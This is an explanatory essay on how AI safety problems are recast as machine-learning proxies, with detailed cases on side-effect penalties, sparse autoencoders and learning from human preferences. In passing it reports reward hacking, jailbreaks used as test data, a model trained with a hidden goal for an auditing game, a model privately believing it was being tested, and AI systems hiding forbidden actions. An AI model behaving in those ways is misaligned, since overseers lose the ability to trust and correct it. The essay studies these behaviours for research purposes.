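# Signs that separated fruitful machine-learning versions of AI safety problems from ones that drifted

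## What it means to recast a safety problem as a machine learning problem

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Nearly all the systems it deals with today are machine learning models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, scores the output, and adjusts those numbers to improve the next score slightly. Machine learning researchers have become very good at raising a score once somebody has defined one, but safety worries, such as the worry that a system might mislead the people who oversee it, rarely come with a score.

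Safety researchers have therefore often restated a worry as something that existing tools can handle, such as a classification task, an extra term in a training objective or a set of test questions. Such a restatement is a *reformulation*. The harmful behaviour, or lack of knowledge about an AI system, that prompted it is the *original failure*. Some reformulations taught the field a good deal about the original failure, while in others researchers kept improving a score that was no longer relevant to it. Eight cases from the decade after 2016 provide some evidence on whether the two kinds showed different signs along the way.

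### The four parts of a reformulation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. If the designer gives reward only for moving the box, the agent will probably knock over the vase, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking that vase, but a room holds many other things that a robot can damage, and nobody can list them all.

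So "the robot breaks things on the way to its goal" becomes "add a penalty to the reward". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, given the state of the world sₜ and the action aₜ. The term d measures how far the resulting state is from a comparison state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The factor β sets how large the penalty for that distance is.

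In an invented example, the route through the vase saves time worth 2 points, and breaking the vase counts as a distance of 1. With β at 5, the shortcut gains 2 points and loses 5, so training steers the agent around the vase. If another agent's task is to make an omelette worth 20 points, and breaking the eggs also counts as a distance of 1, that agent gains 20 points and loses 5, so it breaks the eggs. The same penalty produces both behaviors without anyone having to write a list of forbidden objects.

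The original problem is damage that the designers never thought to rule out. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) explain that this damage matters even if designers correct a faulty reward as soon as they notice it, because the correction does not repair expensive equipment that a factory robot has already broken.

The *tool* is reinforcement learning with a penalty term, and researchers already had both. A reformulation is *tool-driven* when the available methods largely determine its form, which is not a defect in itself.

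The *proxy* is the measurable task or score researchers use to measure their progress. For the vase problem, it is usually how often an agent in a small simulated world reaches its goal without causing the side effect.

The *link* is the claim that progress on the proxy is progress on the original failure. It is the easiest part to leave unstated, and it can fail even in the vase example. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that side effects only stand in for harm to other people, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They also saw that an agent penalized for every change from the starting state would resist changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a toy restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which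 leaves the customer without lunch.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, borrows terms for this trouble from psychologists who design tests. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.) The attribute that a score is meant to measure is its construct, and a score that no longer tracks the construct has lost construct validity. A research programme has the same fault when the link between a safety problem and its machine learning version breaks. There can be more than one such link. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers to those prompts into a number. Either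 step can lose part of what the researchers meant to measure. They note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that users meet.

### Why researchers recast problems

In 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) argued that this led to imprecise speculation, and that it was usually more productive to treat accidents as practical problems with modern machine learning. It described five such problems, using an office cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner (side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It would need to respect its owners' wishes even though they rarely have time to express them (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting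 with ways to mop (safe exploration). After learning its job in an office, it might behave badly on a factory floor (distributional shift). Testing the office robot in the factory would be an *out-of-distribution test*, a test on inputs unlike those in training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also sketched experiments on side effects, beginning with a toy environment meant as a first step toward addressing the original failure. An agent would move a block among vases, with a new random layout each time so that it could not memorise the course. If that worked, the next step might be real environments, and eventually the penalty for side effects should carry over to entirely new applications.

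A later series of essays, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, makes a more general case for recasting safety problems as machine learning problems. One of its three pillars is the precedents of machine learning research, and it objects that research without settled problems and methods does not scale to many researchers. Its core argument is about metrics. Empirical machine learning advances by small improvements, which researchers can recognise only with a metric fine enough to show them. They also need to share that metric, or laboratories using different methods cannot tell whose works better. Human judgement can supply one, but it is slow, expensive and noisy. A field therefore needs to define a good metric before it can iterate on a new problem.

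This account of how machine learning gets things done seems right. It also means that people who have never thought hard about the original worry can contribute. That is the attraction of the approach, but also a danger, because they may not notice when the number no longer measures what the worry was about. The essays compare a good research problem to a wind tunnel, which is simpler than the open road but similar enough for a bicycle designer to learn from it. They acknowledge that some toy problems are too simplified to be useful in this way.

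*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already described how a system can score well on a measure without achieving its designer's purpose. If a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans successfully, and so rewards it for using bleach, the robot can earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Research fields also have targets, such as benchmark scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and training rewards as related cases of one problem, because either can rise while the property it is meant to track remains uncertain.

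A metric-first approach therefore needs a test for which metrics count. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, proposes asking whether success on the proxy task would lead you to believe you had made progress on the real goal. If it wouldn't, you need a different proxy.

### The eight cases

| Case | Worry | Tool | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
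| Learning from human preferences | Designers cannot write down the goal they have in mind | A reward predictor fitted to people's choices between pairs of behaviours | The reward that the predictor assigns |
| Side-effect penalties | An agent does damage that nobody told it to avoid | A penalty term in the reward | Goals reached without the side effect in small simulated worlds |
| Weak-to-strong training | People will have to supervise models more capable than they are | Training a strong model on a weak model's labels | Share of the performance gap between the two that the strong model recovers |
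| Robustness to small image changes | A change too slight for people to notice makes a model fail | Training on deliberately altered images | Accuracy on images altered within a fixed limit |
| Probes for what a model holds true | A model's answers differ from what its internal state represents as true | A linear probe | The probe's accuracy on questions with two possible answers |
| Machine unlearning | A model can give out dangerous or private knowledge | Further training to remove a chosen topic | Low scores on that topic, with other scores intact |
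| Sparse autoencoders | Nobody can read what a model computes | A second network that re-expresses the model's activity as a few features at a time | Accuracy of the reconstruction for a given number of features |
| Truthfulness question sets | Models repeat falsehoods that are common among people | A benchmark of questions that some people get wrong | Share of truthful answers |

While a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fitted weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into an output such as "true" or "false". The probe is deliberately too simple to do much computing of its own, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a way to fit such a probe without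 any labelled answers, by looking for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite outputs.

Several of the other cases also have a paper that is a natural starting point. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour and fitted a reward to their choices. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is part of the work on altered images. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a small model stand in for the human supervisor.

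These reformulations serve different purposes. A side-effect penalty or an unlearning method is meant as a safeguard, a question set is a measurement tool, and weak-to-strong training is an experiment on a stand-in for a situation that did not yet exist in 2023. Nobody could check that stand-in directly against the real situation at the time. A question that is easy to ask about one reformulation can therefore be unfair to another.

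### Four signs, as questions

1. Did researchers check progress on the proxy against the original failure? One would expect this to matter because a rising score looks the same whether the link holds or not, and only such a check can tell.
2. Did the results hold through *scale-up*, the move from small models or toy settings to large models in realistic use? Small settings can leave out the very thing that causes the trouble; side effects, as Amodei and colleagues observed, are much more likely in complex environments.
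3. Did the work face serious *adversarial follow-up*, meaning later work, usually by other people, that tries to break a method or refute its claim? The inventors of a method tend to test for the failures they have thought of, and an attacker goes looking for the rest.
4. When the proxy neared *saturation*, did researchers go back to the original failure, with a harder test or a fresh look at what the old one measured? Saturation is the point at which scores are so near the limit that they no longer separate better from worse, and further gains there say little about anything.

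A "yes" to the question about adversarial follow-up means that somebody tried hard to break the method, whether or not it survived. The field may have learned more from a method that failed publicly than from one that nobody attacked.

Ulurmak and Kurban stress that saturation depends on which models one compares, and that it can occur well below a perfect score. A test that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones. They also cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

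Two comparisons help with all four questions. A *baseline* is a simpler method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something. (Papers on side effects also use the word for the comparison state in the penalty.) *Capabilities correlation* is how closely models' scores on a safety benchmark follow their general ability. When the correlation is high, the scores would probably have risen as models improved, even without safety research.

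### How to judge the outcomes

Each case gets one of three verdicts as of December 2026. It is *fruitful* if its methods or findings now bear on the original failure in current systems, for example because developers use the methods or people who work on the failure rely on the findings. It *drifted* if researchers kept improving the proxy without evidence that the link between the proxy and the failure held. It is *mixed* if part of the work fits each description.

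The sign that asks whether researchers checked the proxy against the original failure overlaps with the outcome it is meant to predict. If nobody ever checked, nobody has evidence that the proxy stayed linked to the failure, so "drifted" follows almost by definition. To keep the two separate, the sign concerns what researchers did while the proxy was still improving, and the verdict rests on everything learned since, including from checks that other people ran years later. The separation is imperfect, so a match between this sign and the outcome deserves more suspicion than a match for the other three.

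A case can also be scientifically fruitful even if it provides no protection. Research on a defence might show why models fail and change how people test them, even though the defence itself stops no determined attacker. The case would count as fruitful because the findings bear on the original failure, but anyone who felt safer after installing the defence would be mistaken. Anyone judging such a case therefore has to say whether they are judging its scientific value or the protection it provides.

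"Drifted" describes what happened to a metric and doesn't imply bad faith. The people who introduced the metric were often the first to point out its limits. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that they did not claim a complete solution and that there might be bad incentives they had not considered. Burns and colleagues listed ways their experiment differs from the situation it stands for. One is that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, so they may copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than the models in the experiment copied a small model's mistakes.

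## Checking the proxy against the original failure: sparse autoencoders

Developers can record every number inside a language model while it writes an answer and still not know why it wrote that answer. The answer itself may not mention what led the model to write it. If training has given a model a goal that nobody intended, the only evidence may be in its activations, which people can't read. The original failure here is a lack of knowledge about the system rather than a particular harmful act.

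From late 2023, many researchers hoped to supply that knowledge with sparse autoencoders. For more than a year, they judged the autoencoders mostly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Then several groups, including people who had worked a lot on the method, checked whether the more accurate autoencoders were also more useful for anything researchers wanted to learn or do.

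### Reading a model as a dictionary problem

An obvious way to read a network is to study one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single unit whose output is one of the activations. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

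The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations, spread across many neurons, and lets the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ  (j = 1, …, m)

Here x is the list of n activations at one point in the model. Each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, such as "this text is in French", and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than activations (m is much larger than n), but on any text nearly all the aⱼ are zero, so only a few features interfere with each other.

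If models work that way, reading one means recovering the directions from many examples of x. This problem is called dictionary learning, and tools for it already exist. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that attempts it. Its encoder turns x into a far longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry zⱼ by a learned direction dⱼ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Researchers call the entries of z latents, and they hope that each latent corresponds to one of the model's real features. To find out what a latent stands for, they look at the texts that activate it most. In early autoencoders, some latents responded to DNA sequences and others to legal language.

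The standard training loss has two parts:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, so every active latent adds to the loss. E means the average over many activations. Some later designs drop the second term and limit the number of active latents directly.

A made-up example with only two activations shows the purpose of the penalty. Suppose the model uses a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), and on some text that feature has strength 5, so x = (3, 4). An autoencoder that has learned this direction can reconstruct x perfectly with one latent at 5. Another that has learned only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can also reconstruct x perfectly, but it needs two latents, at 3 and 4. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first autoencoder and 0.7 for the second, so training favours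 the one that found the real feature.

If the second autoencoder is allowed only one latent, it can use (0, 1) at strength 4, which misses the 3 in the first position. The squared error is 9 out of a squared length of 25, so the autoencoder still accounts for 64% of the activation despite using the wrong direction.

The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

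An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average activation every time. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 20 from their mean and the reconstructions' average squared error is 5.8, the explained variance is 1 − 5.8/20, or 0.71. The formula compares the reconstructions with the activations and not with the model's real features, because nobody knows what those features are. Using this score as a proxy for understanding therefore assumes both that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well from few latents has found the model's own features, and that having these features helps people understand the model.

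### What researchers optimised in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) popularised sparse autoencoders with results on a tiny one-layer model. Anthropic soon trained them on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers measured progress mainly by reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. Kantamneni and colleagues remark that such measures are easy to optimise but may not match the goal of understanding networks better.

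The usual numbers could overstate even how well autoencoders reconstructed activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was hard to see in papers because they reported prediction loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. Leo Gao, who had worked on the GPT-4 autoencoders, basically agreed, and proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain when each latent activates. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

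In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team reports that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made significant tactical errors. The team had hoped that sparse autoencoders might give a readable version of any activation, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it felt it had learned little either way about whether they could. It had found that the method didn't fail when the models got bigger, and that some designs had a lower error. But the error would never reach zero, and nobody could say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be.

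People arguing for a different way of working made that judgement in hindsight, but Nanda's 2024 comment shows that the doubt already existed while the scores were improving.

### A test on harmful requests

By then, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind had run a check, reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, autoencoders should already make something new possible. They therefore wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, with a clear right answer and a strong competing method.

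The team chose the task of detecting whether a user was asking a model for something harmful, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. It compared an ordinary linear probe on all the activations with a probe that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's latents. The team expected the second probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with access to everything can learn patterns that hold only in its training data, whereas a few latents that stood for real concepts, such as violence or danger, should still work on new prompts.

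The training prompts were harmful requests from one dataset and harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, the team attached jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) to some of the harmful requests. It also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by quoting a dangerous question and asking only how many words it contained. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation, and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution set with different source datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

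The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent matched it. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but got worse on unfamiliar ones, while the linear probe hardly did. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

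The team suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little conversation in training, so it trained them further on chats, which helped but not enough. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored only about 0.001 lower on the training prompts than one trained on the original activations, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts. The reconstructions had evidently dropped something that mattered only once the prompts changed, which a test on familiar data alone would have missed. This loss may partly explain why the extra training wasn't enough.

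Two features of the test complicate the result. The linear probe scored 0.999, so the autoencoder could at best match it, though the team would have found it encouraging if the autoencoder had come close by a different route. The autoencoder had also helped the team clean the training data before the comparison. One of the latents that best separated the early training sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which the linear probe would presumably have learned otherwise.

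The team gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It recommended that anyone who continued spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out what limited autoencoders in real tasks.

### The same question on 113 datasets

A single task might suit the method badly. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets and trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included judging whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for conditions in which a small set of meaningful latents should help most: very little training data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test prompts that differ from the training prompts.

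With enough autoencoders and enough datasets, one autoencoder will beat the other methods somewhere by luck. To guard against this, the study simulated a practitioner who picks whichever of several kinds of probe does best on validation data, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options raised the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Results were similar when data was scarce or classes were unequal. Validation data would mislead when labels were wrong or prompts had shifted, so for those cases the study compared the methods directly, and the autoencoders again had no advantage.

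One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, even though its label suggested that it represented the concept of a living room.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look good. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used every word of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes on 60 datasets with ordinary probes that used only the last word. The autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2% when both kinds used only the last word. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

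The most damaging result for the proxy comes from comparing the eight designs. The newer autoencoders reflected more than a year of improvement on the field's main measure. If better reconstruction meant better features, they should also have made better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

These results are not independent of DeepMind's, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But they had already put work into the method, so they had little reason to want it to fail.

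### Does a probe test the right claim?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought both groups were drawing the wrong lesson. In a public exchange with Nanda about the DeepMind results, Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split every activation into concepts people understand and left nothing out, might have lost. A probe limited to a few of those concepts still might not handle new prompts much better than a probe that used everything. The experiment therefore tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. That claim could be false even if autoencoders did exactly what their inventors hoped.

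Marks also thought it was too narrow to blame only autoencoders. People who use a linear probe just as a classifier, without examining the direction it has found, aren't interpreting anything. When such a probe beats autoencoders, the result counts against the need for any interpretability on that task, not just against autoencoders.

Nanda replied that the probing result was only one part of the case. Several other attempts at practical tasks had failed, including an attempt to remove knowledge from a model. Autoencoders had turned out to have many internal flaws, such as missing features. The few successes seemed narrow or contrived, and if the method was as good as people had hoped, good uses should not have been so hard to find. He added that harmful intent was something people needed to detect, so it was a mark against autoencoders that they did it worse than a simple probe, whatever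 the reason. (Whether one should ask a young method for such results so soon is a separate dispute.)

Marks seems to be right on the narrow point. The DeepMind team wrote that it had become much less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, and Kantamneni and colleagues list the same doubt among their limitations. But Nanda's broader argument doesn't depend on the probing test being decisive, and Marks accepted much of it. He agreed that poor reconstructions and blurry features were evidence against autoencoders in particular. He wrote that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should probably change their views substantially. He had never counted on one himself, and thought of autoencoders as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to how the model works.

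Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the bias by switching off latents that looked related to gender, without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Few other methods can be used without such examples. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident the technique would work on harder cases, though he still thought the argument for it was sound.

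### Tests with known features and random parts

Marks's objection leaves open whether autoencoders find a model's real features. Testing this requires data whose real features are known, so Korznikov and colleagues made some. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and created artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time, as the superposition equation describes. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents, 3,200, and a target of 20 active ones. Then they counted how many of the true directions had a close match among the learned ones.

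They tested four leading designs: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK. In the easier version, every feature was equally common. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of 3,200. TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all from among the most common.

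So four autoencoders with about the same proxy score differed roughly fivefold in what the proxy was supposed to indicate. The concentration on common features is also a problem for safety, because the concepts safety researchers most want to find, such as an intention to deceive, may well be rare. One limitation is that the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts, though Korznikov and colleagues think more realistic data would only be harder.

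Real models offer no list of true features to check against, so for those the researchers used a different comparison. They trained autoencoders in which some part stayed random, and asked whether the standard tests could tell them from normal ones. In one version the decoder's directions were random and never changed. In another the same was true of the encoder, which decides when each latent activates. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the made-up example above, the real feature and the wrong direction have a similarity of 0.8.)

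The results below are for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. The concept test measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story; guessing scores 0.5. The editing test measures whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

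| Version | Explained variance | Concept test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Another test measured how interpretable the latents were. One language model described a latent after seeing texts that activated it, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Partly random autoencoders scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

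Korznikov and colleagues summarise this by saying that their random baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), the concept test (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). That is somewhat too strong, because the 0.69 and the 0.73 belong to different versions of the baseline, and neither version does well on both tests. Across the two models and three layers they studied, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the concept test, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

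The version that does best at editing isn't very random either. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, which leaves a lot of room to learn. But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

Even with these qualifications, the results show a weakness in the tests. On its own, a score of 0.87 for interpretability or 0.69 on the concept test would have looked like evidence that an autoencoder had found real features, yet autoencoders with random parts get such scores too. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. TopK succeeded with artificial data, but on real activations its partly random versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing how the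 field evaluates autoencoders, not passing a verdict on the method.

Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the autoencoder. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research to brain imaging, where researchers once showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, which have learned nothing to explain. Probes and several other methods have the same weakness.

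### Where autoencoders did help

In most of the successes that survived comparison with simpler methods, the researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone first has to think of harmful intent and collect examples. An autoencoder produces its latents without being given a topic, and a person can look through them for surprises. The question-mark latent in DeepMind's data was one such surprise. Kantamneni and colleagues found another in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent for punctuation did suspiciously well there because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

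Both examples concern flaws in datasets, and simpler methods can find such flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation problem again by running an ordinary probe over millions of words and looking at what it responded to most. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also credits autoencoders with discoveries about models themselves. Autoencoders helped show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead without mentioning it in their output. By then, the DeepMind team considered autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery, but thought that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

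The discovery most relevant to safety came from a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using tools that included sparse autoencoders.

This proxy is much closer to the original failure than explained variance is. The worry is that a model has a goal its developers don't know about, and this proxy measures whether people who haven't been told the goal can find it. The organisers know the goal, so they can reject a plausible but false explanation. A tool can raise the score only by helping someone learn something true about the model, at least as long as the teams have no easier way to find the goal.

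Marks noted afterwards that semantic search, a simpler method that looks for passages by meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. The game therefore showed that autoencoders can contribute to an audit, but not that they were necessary for this one. A goal that researchers plant on purpose may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

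### Autoencoders in late 2026

Fully understanding a large model is still far off. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes attempts by the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, to fully understand very small networks. The largest network its researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They failed to understand one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

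Anthropic, whose researchers did more than anyone to popularize autoencoders, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has become more urgent. The newest Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were computing when they did so.

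Sparse autoencoders remain in use within this narrower programme. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new variant. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) kept the basic idea but replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair only for accurate reconstruction, so in principle the text could be nonsense that only the second copy can decode.

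This is the old proxy again, but the researchers did not rely on it as evidence. They measured how informative the descriptions were, and found that this increased during training in three Claude models. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents beat the baselines, in some cases without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic then used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though these tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

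Sparse autoencoders are a mixed case by the standard set out earlier. Competition to improve reconstructions drifted for a year or more, but the tools and the practice of testing them on audits are now relevant to the original failure in current systems.

The superposition hypothesis is also in dispute. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the image model in which researchers had found much of their early evidence. He blames flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for reading it. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, make at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. In a companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that individual neurons are sparse and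 that short descriptions can capture what they do. Cammarata calls his conclusion a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers could have studied the neurons directly, and they could not have learned this from improvements in explained variance.

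## Holding up as models grew: learning from human preferences

Researchers had trouble checking sparse autoencoders because nobody has a list of a model's real features. Learning from human preferences looks easier to check, because it aims to give people what they want, and researchers can ask them whether they got it. The method began with simulated robots and video games in 2017, and five years later it was part of how companies trained chatbots. Over those years, however, the evidence that a model that scores well does what people want got weaker.

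The original problem is that designers cannot write down the goal they have in mind. A formula for a simulated robot's backflip would have to specify the height, the rotation and the landing, and an agent trained on it would exploit whatever the formula left out. But almost anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train agents, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

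### From choices to a reward

The system in training, called the policy, produces pairs of outputs, and a person picks the better one in each pair. Researchers then fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so its outputs score higher.

To turn choices into numbers, researchers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests:

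P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 2 and summary B at 1. The formula then gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, as the probability that a person prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, in which case training pulls the two scores towards each other. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability.

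The formula treats an odd choice as noise, which averages out over many comparisons, but a mistake that most people share does not. If 70% of people prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that gap more precise but does not correct the mistake.

The link between the proxy and the original failure therefore holds only if the reward model predicts people's choices, even for outputs unlike any in its training data, and those choices match what people really want.

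### Robots, summaries and instructions

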